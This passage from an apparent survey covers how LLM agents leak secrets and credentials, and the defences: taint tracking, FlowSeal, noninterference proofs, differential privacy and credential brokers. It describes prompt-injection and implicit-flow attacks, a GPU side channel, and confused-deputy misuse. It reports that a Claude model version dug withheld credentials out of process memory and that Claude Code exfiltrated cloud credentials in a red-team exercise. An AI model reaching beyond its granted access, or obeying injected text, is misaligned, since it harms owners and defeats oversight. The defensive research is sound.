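NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to the source's text and checks whether the marker reappears in the agent's action. If it doesn't, NeuroTaint looks for shared strings of characters, then for similar meaning, first in the whole source and then in smaller pieces. Comparing meaning can catch a confidential note that the agent has rewritten in its own words. NeuroTaint also saves its records between sessions, so it can trace a report back to a document the agent stored days earlier.

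A source can influence an action without any of its text appearing in the action. In one example, a search result contains an instruction for an agent to submit its work to an attacker's address. To detect this influence, NeuroTaint replaces the search result with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. The model's answer is a prediction, because NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again.

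The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow from source to action. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. The researchers report an F1 score of 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of flows found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

That comparison is weak evidence about FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it. The version in the test raised an alarm when it detected a path from a source to an action. The original labels everything the model writes after reading a source and blocks forbidden calls. It should catch the redirected search results, because the agent chose to send them after reading untrusted text. The test version also raised no alarms on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests it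 didn't work properly there.

The agent in the main test ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that follows injected instructions fairly easily. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint found only 54.7 percent of the labelled flows. Some of the missing flows probably never happened, because a stronger model can refuse before it reaches the harmful action. The researchers also had Opus 4.6 review NeuroTaint's alarms from the main test. It dismissed all 16 false alarms but also some real ones, which lowered the share of labelled flows caught from 93.5 to 89.5 percent.

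NeuroTaint blocks nothing, so it doesn't stop the agent from finishing its work, but it also can't prevent a leak. It is more useful for credentials than for most secrets, because the owner can replace a leaked key. But a random key has no meaning to compare, so the similarity checks would probably miss an encoded copy, and NeuroTaint's threat model excludes some kinds of hidden encoding.

### Requests that don't look like requests

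A person can also get secrets out of an agent without planting any instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that hold one person's private records while dealing with other people. In its running example, Jane's agent has information about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to find out about it.

The main target was a system prompt that an earlier automated search had produced. It tells the agent to verify who is asking, request Mark's consent and wait for Mark's own reply. Earlier attacks, including some that faked Mark's consent, got only 2 or 3 percent of the private items past this prompt. The new attacks are designed not to look like requests for information, so the agent often doesn't start the procedure.

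| Attack | What Emily does | Items leaked with the consent prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | Asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Cleaning up | Lists true and false facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | Asks the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks for the details | 43.8% | 2.2% |

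The clean-up attack is an example of an implicit flow. The agent writes nothing secret, but it deletes the false facts and leaves the true ones on the page. A similar trick might reveal a key. Emily could list every possible first character, have the agent delete the wrong ones, and repeat this for each position. Shim and colleagues tested personal facts, not keys, so it's unclear whether this would work.

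They didn't attack FIDES, but they suggest it would be vulnerable because its model enforces the policies. In the design Costa and colleagues describe, however, ordinary software enforces them. Whether the attacks would work probably depends on how Emily reaches the agent. FIDES labels a message untrusted if it arrives through an email tool, but treats Emily as its trusted user if Emily is chatting with the agent directly.

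The researchers' remedy, FlowSeal, moves enforcement into code that the agent can't influence. It keeps a list of private records and their owners, tracks which ones the agent has read, and intercepts every attempt to write or share. It allows writes to approved recipients and blocks writes to banned ones. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the private records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". This checker never sees the conversation, so Emily can't use the conversation to pass off the disclosure as harmless teamwork.

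FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7 percent for the consent prompt. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut leaks from the clean-up attack to zero, compared with 34.7 percent under a defence that only advised the agent. But FlowSeal was also overcautious. When Mark was willing to consent, the agent shared the requested items only 32.7 percent of the time, about half the next lowest rate among the defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

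The formal guarantee holds only if the checker makes no mistakes, and the checker is a language model. When a rule that approved everything replaced the checker, 24.9 percent of items leaked in the shared-work attack. A rule that blocked everything sent to unknown recipients reduced leaks to 1.3 percent, but the agent then completed no harmless tasks.

Deciding whether to mention Mark's health is difficult because it depends on who is asking and why, but a fixed rule can restrict a payment key to the payment service, as long as the model has only a name for the key. Once the model has read the key itself, any message it writes might contain an encoded copy. A rule strict enough to stop every copy would also block the reply about the parcel.

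## Why is noninterference hard to obtain for a learned model?

With noninterference, the shop's assistant could read the payment key and still safely tell a customer about a parcel, because its replies wouldn't depend on the key. The owner could let every reply through without worrying about hidden copies of the key. Nobody has shown that an ordinary language model has this property, and there are good reasons to think none does.

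### Attention connects everything

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates those lists in a series of layers. In most models, information moves between tokens through attention. At each layer, attention gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted average of their numbers to the current token's list. The formula for these weights can make them very small but never exactly zero, so the credential's tokens contribute at least slightly to everything the model writes afterwards.

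These contributions could in principle cancel out. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that when a developer picks a model's starting weights at random, as is standard, there is zero chance that two different prompts will lead to the same internal state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to next-token probabilities, so swapping one key for another should change those probabilities.

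The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers, whereas real computers round them, and it doesn't establish how large the change is. A change in the tenth decimal place would break noninterference without giving a customer any useful information. But some changes are large. Bhardwaj and colleagues used lists of random numbers to identify which of seven cases a model was in. They were right 69 percent of the time on Qwen3-8B, 59 percent on Phi-3.5-Mini and 44 percent on OLMo-2-7B, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

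### Training rewards the use of context

Developers train a model to predict the next token from everything before it, so the model learns to use anything that improves the prediction. For example, text that mentions a code often repeats it later. Further training teaches the model to obey the system prompt, and it can obey "never reveal 4821" only by treating 4821 differently from other numbers. Models that gave away their secret number by avoiding it in random lists were following this kind of instruction too broadly.

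A developer could also penalise a model during training whenever its replies changed with the key. That would probably reduce the leak, but the developer would have to rely on tests to find out whether it worked for keys and prompts outside the training data.

### Nobody can test every prompt and every key

As with ordinary programs, testing can disprove noninterference with one pair of keys, but can't prove it without trying every pair with every prompt.

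Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, analysed the easier problem of whether any prompt in a given set makes a model output its secret in a recognisable form. Anyone who finds such a prompt can prove the leak by showing it. Proving that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete for models that always answer the same prompt in the same way, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every model, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular model might still be easy to certify. Feng and Stiller did find a fast method for a very simple design in which only the last layer has access to the whole text, but the problem became hard again with two such layers, and commercial models have dozens.

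To measure how much ordinary testing misses, researchers planted secrets in models and recorded the replies to all 4,096 prompts in a small set. Thirty combinations of model and secret leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have missed every leak in 41 percent of those combinations. If only one prompt in the set leaks, such a test misses it 15 times out of 16.

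Even the complete check wasn't quite conclusive, because the verdict for one of 48 combinations depended on whether the computer processed the prompts one at a time or in batches. This is presumably because batching changes how the computer rounds numbers. An operator would therefore need to test the exact software that customers use.

Testing for noninterference is harder still because the tester has to compare probabilities. Suppose a word appears in 1.0 percent of replies with one key and 1.1 percent with another. A tester would need well over 100,000 replies with each key to detect the difference reliably, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values.

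### Which strings should the model ignore?

An ordinary program keeps its key in a named variable, so a programmer can specify exactly what must not affect the output. A prompt has no such variables. The assistant's reply should depend on a customer's order number and not on the payment key, but both are strings of letters and digits. Somebody has to mark the secret strings in every email, settings file and error log that enters the context.

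*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for limiting the influence of sensitive text, but the guarantee covers only the passages someone has marked as sensitive. That marking will sometimes be wrong. On a collection of court judgments, ready-made software missed 3.9 percent of the sensitive passages.

Marking the secret may not be enough. If the owner's PIN is a year of birth, a birthday greeting elsewhere in the context reveals it. The owner may also want some changes to the key to affect the reply, since a good assistant would report that a key had expired or that somebody had mistyped it. The specification must therefore define which keys are interchangeable, for example all valid keys with the same permissions.

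### Blocking attention inside the model

If attention carries the key's influence, one remedy is to block that attention. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), which blocks attention between tokens according to how far the operator trusts their sources. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, tool results, documents and web pages. A cryptographic signature on each token prevents anyone from changing its rank.

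Gupta's theorem concerns a token *p* from a less trusted source than another token *q*. It states that

∂H<sub>q</sub> / ∂e<sub>p</sub> = 0,

where e<sub>p</sub> is the list of numbers that represents *p* at the start and H<sub>q</sub> is the model's internal state at *q* after the last layer. In other words, changing *p* has no effect on what the model computes at *q*, so a web page can't alter how the model processes the system prompt.

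The theorem guarantees integrity. A payment key in the system prompt has the highest rank, and the shop needs to stop the key from influencing replies to strangers. That influence runs in the opposite direction from the kind the theorem rules out, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can keep a secret, despite the paper's title.

The proof also contains a mistake. It requires trusted positions to ignore less trusted ones, but the paper's formula stops less trusted positions from reading more trusted ones. CIV gives each word of a reply the lowest rank of anything before it, so a reply to a customer would rank below the system prompt. The formula might therefore protect a key in the system prompt, but it would also hide the owner's instructions from the reply.

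Even without the mistake, the theorem would add little in an ordinary chat. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so a customer's message already can't affect how the model processes the system prompt before it. The message can affect the reply, which comes after both. Gupta reports that CIV stopped all 346 attacks in two collections, roughly half of which worked on the unprotected model. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a secret affects the model's harmless replies.

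To protect a secret, a mask has to block everything that leaves the secret's position. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) shows that the model's other computations are then identical for any two secrets of the same length, and confirms this on ten models. This is noninterference for text in the context window. But the model can't use the secret at all, so it couldn't copy the key into a request to the payment service. Russinovich acknowledges that deleting the secret before the model reads it is simpler when a trusted program can do it.

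### Separating secrets before the model reads them

Other researchers have obtained noninterference for training data. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) trains a separate component, called an expert, for each security domain, such as one department's files, so that each domain's data affects only its own expert. If the system runs only the experts a user is permitted to use, the finance department's files can't affect answers to users without access to the finance expert.

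Wutschitz and colleagues compared two other ways to get this guarantee. One trains a separate model for each group of users. The other trains a single model on public data and lets it look up only documents that everyone in the group may read. They found that looking up documents worked better and adapted more easily to changes in access, because it didn't require retraining.

These designs choose what the model receives according to who will see its answer, rather than making it ignore something it has already read. A shop could do the same with a credential by running one session that holds the key and another, without the key, that writes to customers. The harness would also have to check anything that passed between the sessions, because a message from the session with the key could contain an encoded copy of the key.

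### Proving noninterference for the harness

Garby and colleagues assume that the model may leak anything it reads and prove noninterference for the software around it. Their programming language for agents, LLMbda, treats the model as an arbitrary random function that takes a conversation and returns a reply. The probabilities of the replies may depend on the conversation in any way, so the proof holds even if an attacker controls the model.

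Like FIDES, the harness gives everything the model writes, including any program, the combined label of the conversation. To stop this rule from blocking the reply about the parcel, LLMbda has commands to fork and clear conversations. An agent can have the model read a secret file in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. The answer is still labeled secret, but the main conversation doesn't take on that label.

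To state the theorem, let μ<sub>0</sub>(*y*) and μ<sub>1</sub>(*y*) be the probabilities that an outsider sees the result *y* when the agent runs with two different keys. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or the harness stops them. The theorem states that

C<sub>0</sub> ∼ C<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>0</sub> ∼ e<sub>1</sub> ⟹ μ<sub>0</sub> ⌣ μ<sub>1</sub>.

Here C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> are the starting conversations, e<sub>0</sub> and e<sub>1</sub> are the agent's programs with their data, and ∼ means that the outsider can't tell the two apart. μ<sub>0</sub> and μ<sub>1</sub> are compatible, written μ<sub>0</sub> ⌣ μ<sub>1</sub>, if some third set of probabilities ω adds up to at most 1 and is at least as large as both for every result.

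Suppose the shop's agent can send only two messages, and 2 percent of its runs never finish.

| What the customer sees | With key A | With key B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel has shipped" | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| "Your parcel is late" | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Total | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The theorem allows this difference because the last column adds up to at most 100 percent and can serve as ω. If the figures for key B were 55 and 43 percent, the column would add up to 103 percent, which the theorem rules out.

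Compatibility also gives the limit described earlier. If d<sub>0</sub> and d<sub>1</sub> are the chances that a run doesn't finish with each key, then

½ Σ |μ<sub>0</sub>(*y*) − μ<sub>1</sub>(*y*)| ≤ (d<sub>0</sub> + d<sub>1</sub>) / 2.

In the table, both sides equal 0.02, so the example leaks as much as the theorem permits. After one session, an outsider guessing which of the two keys the shop uses would be right at most 51 percent of the time. But *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) proves that the limits for separate sessions add up. After 50 sessions, the total reaches 1 and no longer restricts how much can leak. An operator could respond by replacing the key after a set number of unfinished runs.

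The proof uses an imaginary version of the agent that replaces each calculation with an empty value as soon as the calculation's label becomes secret. This version never uses the key, so each result an outsider can see has the same probability with either key. Skipping calculations can only make the agent more likely to finish, so each of these results is at least as likely as with the real agent. The imaginary agent's probabilities therefore serve as ω.

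Garby and colleagues wrote both the proof and the harness in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The theorem therefore applies to the code that runs the agent rather than to a simplified description of it. It does not cover the part of the code that contacts the model over the network.

### What the guarantee costs

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The table shows the share of attack-free runs in which each agent completed its task.

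| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |

Randori performed about as well as CaMeL without policies, and with so few tasks the differences could easily be chance. Randori outperformed CaMeL with policies, perhaps partly because it implements only some of those policies and so has looser rules.

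Injected instructions succeeded in only two of 1,296 trials, both involving the task described earlier, in which the agent pays a bill from a file that the attacker has replaced. About two-thirds of the trials posed little threat because the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never include. Even among the other 423, the success rate was less than half a percent.

Both successful attacks depended on endorsement, the exception that lets an agent treat untrusted data as trusted. Without endorsement, Randori resisted every attack but completed fewer tasks.

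An owner who allows endorsement gives up some of the protection against strangers influencing the agent's actions. How much protection is lost depends on what the agent endorses. If it endorses one of four fixed categories for an email, the sender controls at most two bits. If it endorses an account number, the sender may be able to choose who gets paid. The basic language does not stop the agent from endorsing too much.

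The protection for secrets still holds after endorsement, but the benchmark provides less evidence about secrecy because it mainly measures whether planted instructions succeed. The simulated bank and its tools also exist entirely inside LLMbda, so connecting the agent to a real bank would add software that the proof doesn't cover.

### Leaks through shared hardware

LLMbda's theorem covers only what an outsider learns from the agent's results. A real outsider might also learn from how hard the computer is working. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who never contacts the agent or sees its replies, but runs another program on the same graphics processor. Many models use only some of their components for each token, and the context affects which ones. A different system prompt can therefore change how long the same request takes, and the attacker can detect the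 change from delays in their own program.

The secret was which of two approval rules the system prompt contained. One told the agent to ask the user before taking a consequential action, and the other told it to act without asking. In the main test, the attacker identified the rule 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On tasks where both rules led to the same decision, the decision alone revealed nothing about the rule, but the attacker still identified it 89 percent of the time.

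The study's conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew both rules and the exact tasks and had already measured them on the same processor. Measuring also made the agent take about three times as long, which an operator might notice. The study doesn't show that a neighbour could steal a payment key, because telling two known rules apart reveals one bit, and nobody could measure every possible key in advance.

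The signal disappeared when the attacker's program ran in a separate partition of the processor. Fu and colleagues also removed the rule from the prompt and had ordinary software apply it after the model proposed an action. The attacker's accuracy then fell from 96 percent to about chance, although a different attack might do better.

### Allowing a small leak

An owner who can't get noninterference might settle for a limit on how much each reply reveals. Suppose that for any two keys *s* and *s*′ and any reply *y*,

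Pr[*y* | *s*] ≤ e<sup>0.01</sup> × Pr[*y* | *s*′].

Differential privacy, applied to the key instead of a person's data, limits how much a change of key can alter the probability of any reply. For example, if a reply has a 1 percent chance with one key, the limit could require it to have between a 0.99 and a 1.01 percent chance with any other.

The factors multiply from one reply to the next. After 1,000 replies, the evidence can favour one key over another by at most

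(e<sup>0.01</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> = e<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22,000,

which is 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4 bits. That is harmless for a random 128-bit key. An attacker's chance of guessing it in one try would rise from 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> to at most about 1 in 2<sup>113</sup>. A four-digit PIN carries only 13.3 bits, so this limit would allow the replies to reveal it completely.

The calculation overstates the risk to the PIN, because it assumes that every reply points towards the right answer as strongly as the limit allows. Replies can't keep doing that. Their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the PIN is, so if the right PIN makes some replies more likely, it must make others less likely. A standard theorem about repeated use of differential privacy accounts for this. Except with a probability of one in a million, 1,000 replies would shift the odds by a factor of at most about 6, which leaves the attacker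 with roughly a 6 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN. By the theorem's bound, the guarantee becomes useless for a PIN after about 19,000 replies, which a busy assistant could send.

Current models don't come close to meeting this limit for short secrets. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its protected two-digit number 2.7 times less often than chance, a factor of about e<sup>1</sup>. A single number in a list can therefore reveal far more than the limit allows for a whole reply.

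Estimating how much a model leaks doesn't limit how much it can leak. *GIF* (2026) describes software that runs alongside a model and scores how strongly each labelled token affects a later one. A separate component uses those scores and other evidence to decide whether to allow the output. The scores could show that a key strongly affected a reply, but they don't guarantee that its effect will be weak on other prompts.

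### Enforcing a limit on each reply

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to give the assistant fewer possible replies. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) proves that the earlier limit for programs without randomness, the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, also holds for programs that use it. An assistant that chooses among four standard messages therefore reveals at most two bits per message. But 64 such messages could carry a whole 128-bit key, so the operator would also need to limit the number of messages.

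DP-Fusion allows free text. For each token, it runs the model once with the secret in the context and once with blanks of the same length in its place, then blends the two sets of probabilities:

*p* = λ *p*<sub>secret</sub> + (1 − λ) *p*<sub>blank</sub>.

It chooses the largest λ that keeps the blend within a fixed distance of the version with blanks. If λ is zero, the secret has no influence.

Small limits for each token can add up to a large limit for the whole text. Thareja and colleagues used the method to paraphrase court judgments in up to 900 tokens, and the limit for a whole text ranged from e<sup>16</sup> to e<sup>66</sup>. The upper limit is about 95 bits, enough to reveal a random code of 16 letters and digits. The guarantee also includes a 1 in 1,000 allowance for failure, which is ten times the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN.

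The attacks tested revealed much less than these limits permit. Each attack had to pick the hidden passage from five candidates, and the best one at each DP-Fusion setting was right 27 to 29 percent of the time. The best attack was right 29 percent of the time when the model was given the document with the private text blanked out, and 63 percent when it was given the original with an instruction to protect privacy. But DP-Fusion's paraphrases were hardly better than those made from the blanked-out document. A model acting as judge preferred DP-Fusion's paraphrase in 45 percent of comparisons at the strictest setting and 56 percent at the loosest.

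*InvisibleInk* (2025) also applies differential privacy to private text that a model receives during inference. It limits the scores the model can give to possible next tokens and then picks one of those tokens at random.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ADLER, a system designed to protect private documents from the company running the model as well as from readers of its answers. A small model on the user's computer reads the document, while a larger model in the cloud receives only the question and the answer so far. This prevents a leak that can occur in a common arrangement for combining two models, where the small model sends draft words to the large one for approval. When Yuan and colleagues tested that arrangement with a six-digit code hidden in a document, the small model sent the whole code to the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of 48 sessions, although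 the code never appeared in an answer.

ADLER also keeps a running total of how far the private document has shifted the answer's probabilities and stops using the document when the total reaches a chosen budget. It measures the budget in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. A random six-digit code carries 13.8 nats, but a budget of 4 nats could still give an attacker up to a 34 percent chance of guessing it, because the budget limits the average leak and so allows a small chance of revealing everything. Budgets for separate answers also add up. In the test with the hidden code, however, budgets of 4 and 16 nats kept the code out of every answer.

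The budget matters a lot when the answer depends on the private text. Yuan and colleagues hid the numbers in school maths problems from the cloud model. The smaller of their two local models solved 41 percent of the problems alone and 83 percent with ADLER and an unlimited budget. But the answers used 52 to 72 nats on average, and with a budget of 16 nats or less, ADLER did little better than the cloud model without the numbers.

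A maths problem is useless without its numbers, but the shop's assistant doesn't need the payment key to explain a late parcel. The owner could therefore set ADLER's budget for the key, or DP-Fusion's λ, to zero without making the reply worse. The model would then write as if the key weren't there, so the owner might as well leave it out of the context.

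## Can an agent use a credential it never sees?

A credential broker lets the shop's assistant issue refunds without having the payment key in its context window. The broker is usually a proxy, a program that the agent's requests pass through on their way to the internet.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the assistant decides to refund $40 on order 1042. Its code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that has no copy of the key, and sends a request like this:

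```
POST https://api.payments.example/refunds
Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_KEY

order=1042&amount=40
```

`$PAYMENT_KEY` is a placeholder, and a careful broker would handle the request as follows:

1. The sandbox sends the request to the broker, which is its only route to the internet.
2. The broker checks the destination. The owner has approved `api.payments.example` for this key, so the request may continue.
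3. The broker checks the scope, meaning what the agent may do at that address. The owner might allow it to create refunds but not to change the shop's bank details.
4. The broker fetches the real key from a separate store, puts it in place of the placeholder and forwards the request.
5. The payment service replies. The broker removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the harness, which adds it to the model's context.

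Developers can already use versions of this. OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for a tool that lets models run commands, describes a separate program that replaces placeholders such as `$API_KEY` with real values, but only for approved domains. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, uses no placeholder. Its proxy attaches a key to any request that matches the owner's rules, sends requests to other permitted sites without a key, and blocks everything else. Docker keeps keys in the computer's password store, outside the sandbox, and separates supplying a key from approving its use.

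The destination check has to be strict. The proxy described in OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, accepts only exact host names. It also doesn't follow redirects, so an approved site can't redirect a request carrying the key to another address.

Programs normally encrypt requests before sending them, which would stop a broker from finding the placeholder. OpenClaw gets around this with a certificate that makes the agent's programs accept the proxy as the other end of the connection. The proxy decrypts the request, inserts the key and encrypts it again for the real service.

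### Why the key's value stays secret

If the shop replaces its key with another that has the same permissions, the model still starts with the same context, so each possible output has the same probability as before. The payment service treats the two keys alike, so its replies and the model's next context also have the same probabilities as before. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the agent satisfies noninterference for the key's value. This holds for any model, including one that an attacker controls, because it doesn't depend on how the model turns its context into text.

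*PACE* (2026) proves a related result about trusted code that acts on values a model has chosen. The proof assumes that the secret affects neither the code's output nor the model's choice of values. *PACE* notes that the second assumption amounts to noninterference for the model. This is a strong assumption if the model has read the secret, but a broker makes it true by keeping the secret from the model.

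OpenClaw's placeholders nearly meet this guarantee. Each is an encrypted copy of the key, which the proxy decrypts when it forwards a request. If the agent prints the placeholder, the context does depend on the key, and only the encryption keeps the key secret. That is good enough in practice, but a fixed name such as `$PAYMENT_KEY` avoids the problem.

### How the key could get back in

The proof fails if the key returns to the context by another route, such as a reply from the service. In OpenAI's example, the model's task is to call httpbin.org, a testing site that sends back the headers it receives, and report what it sees. The documentation describes no filter on replies, so the model would presumably read the test key. OpenClaw acknowledges that its proxy can't prevent an approved site from sending a key back.

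OpenClaw's proxy replaces placeholders with real keys in the body of a request as well as in its headers, which an attacker might be able to exploit. If the attacker persuaded the assistant by email to write the placeholder in a refund's comment field, the payment service might store the real key in a comment that someone could read later. A broker can prevent this by inserting the key only where the service expects it. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, also scans web addresses and request bodies for stray placeholders and known secrets.

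Filtering replies can reveal a short secret. If a broker blanks out a four-digit PIN, an attacker who gets a service to return all 10,000 possible PINs can see which one is missing. A model that avoids writing its secret number can leak it in the same way. The attack won't work against a long random key.

Logs and error messages can contain keys too. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in its gateway, which forwards requests to many AI companies. The bug could copy request headers, including plain-text keys, into the gateway's logs and monitoring data. If the owner later asked an agent to find out why a request had failed, the agent might read those logs.

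The agent must also be unable to read the broker's memory or files. OpenClaw warns that a model provider's key hidden from the model remains in the memory of the program that uses it, and that the agent's tools can still read keys left in ordinary files. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions of the model searched for credentials the company had withheld, and in several cases got them by inspecting the memory of running programs.

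Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude read a file of cloud credentials and sent the contents outside the company in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so the model had little basis for recognizing them as malicious. If the agent had been unable to read the file, every attempt would have failed.

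*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends removing variables with secret-sounding names from the environment of every command an agent runs. It suggests testing this by planting a fake secret under each kind of name and checking that the agent's commands can't find it.

### Testing a broker from the inside

Kenney and colleagues ran a larger set of checks on 27 September 2026, using the vault their own company sells. The agent's code receives the name of a connector, which is the vault's record for one service, and the vault adds the key to requests for that service.

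The researchers ran two experiments inside the sandbox, one with a connector for the economic data service FRED and one with a connector for GitHub. They decided in advance what each probe should find. Their code searched its environment variables, 12 common hiding places for credentials and the headers of its own requests. It tried to get credentials from the cloud computer it was running on. It also contacted sites that repeat the headers they receive, and services that the connectors didn't cover.

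All 16 probes had the expected result. GitHub accepted a request from code that had no key, and the key didn't appear anywhere it shouldn't. GitHub's acceptance matters because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have leaked nothing.

The FRED connector was secure but didn't work. The vault put the key in a header instead of the web address, where FRED requires it, so the request was rejected. A broker must be configured correctly for each service, and a key in a web address needs extra care because software often logs addresses.

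Sixteen hand-picked probes can't show how often a vault would fail. The researchers followed a fixed script and didn't run prompt injections against an agent, which they say would be the most valuable next test. They also didn't test redirects or an approved service that had turned hostile. The sites that repeated headers should never have received the key, so the experiments don't show whether an approved service could return the key in a reply.

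### A proposed common design

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey from March, found that agent developers still handle secrets in ad hoc ways. That month, Hartman (2026) proposed a common design, *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit, and has no formal standing as a standard. Its expiry date was 30 September 2026.

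Hartman describes three ways for a broker to provide access:

| Method | What the agent receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No real credential | Every request takes an extra step, and all of them stop if the proxy fails |
| Minting | A temporary token with narrow permissions | The service has to support such tokens |
| Wrapping | The real key, which the broker cancels afterwards | The key keeps working if the cancellation fails |

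The draft recommends minting tokens wherever the service supports it, because the agent can then contact the service directly and the large cloud providers already issue such tokens. This is faster but gives up some secrecy, because the agent briefly holds a real credential. The earlier proof therefore doesn't cover the token unless the harness keeps it away from both the model and the code the model runs.

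Hartman also splits the broker into two parts. One decides whether to approve each request, and the other only delivers credentials. Someone who broke into the first part could approve requests but couldn't read the credentials.

The agent must give a reason for each request, but the broker ignores it when deciding whether to approve the request, because a hijacked model could write a convincing one. The reason is only for people investigating an incident later. The network must also block the agent from contacting services directly, because a hijacked agent might try to bypass the broker.

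### What a stolen token is worth

The draft's sample request is for a token that lasts 60 seconds and lets an agent post in one Slack channel. A thief who copied it could do very little, but a stolen unrestricted key would work until somebody noticed. If that took 30 days, the thief could use the key for more than 4,000 times as long as a ten-minute token.

Expiry would have helped LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file containing the key but didn't cancel the key, and an attacker used it in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces three stolen GitHub tokens and a malicious release of LiteLLM's software back to that key. A key that expired after even a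 month would have been useless by October.

A thief with access to the agent's computer can use a token before it expires. Hartman therefore ties each token to the agent that asked for it. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, gives the public one to the broker and signs every request with the private one. A thief can't use the token without the private key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping that key in hardware, where it would be much harder to copy.

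Tokens can also get narrower as one agent passes work to another. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker exchanges the first agent's token for a new one whose permissions must satisfy

cap<sub>2</sub> ⊆ cap<sub>1</sub>.

The second agent can therefore never do more than the first, and can usually do less. The broker blocked all four attacks in the researchers' tests, including token theft, while an ordinary setup blocked none. A July 2026 Internet-Draft by Sweeney adds cascading revocation, so cancelling one token also cancels any derived from it.

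Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that narrow permissions alone aren't enough, because they rest on a guess about what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving. In Anthropic's earlier design, the model's code ran in the same container as its credentials. The company now keeps credentials where that code can't reach them, such as in a vault behind a proxy.

### Misusing a key without stealing it

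An email can still lead the assistant to refund a stranger. The broker adds the key because the request goes to the right address and is for something the assistant is allowed to do. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its own authority.

Kenney and colleagues scored the threats to an agent before and after adding their vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible because a vault doesn't reduce what a key allows.

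Tighter rules on how a credential is used can help. *Aegis OS* gives the example of an agent whose GitHub token works only at GitHub's own address. The agent could still use it to post private code on a public GitHub page. *Aegis OS* also lets the owner restrict the token to particular actions and paths, which would block the public post. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents at a healthcare company, adds limits on the number and size of requests.

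Such rules can't distinguish an honest refund from a fraudulent one, since both use the same path. The shop's broker would need to check the order against the shop's records, as a CaMeL policy could, and perhaps limit total refunds per day. An attacker could still lie about a late parcel, but these checks would limit how much the shop could lose.

*Delegation Without Trust* lists the confused deputy among the attacks its broker blocks, but the broker blocks this attack only when the request exceeds what the token permits. The paper acknowledges that a hijacked agent can still use everything within its permissions.

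The owner could approve each refund personally, but Willison's worry that people will click "OK" without reading seems justified. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission requests, and that they paid less attention as they saw more of them. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't measure how often people made mistakes. Hartman suggests limiting the number of requests and occasionally making a harmless one look suspicious to check that the approver is paying attention.

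### A broker is a tempting target

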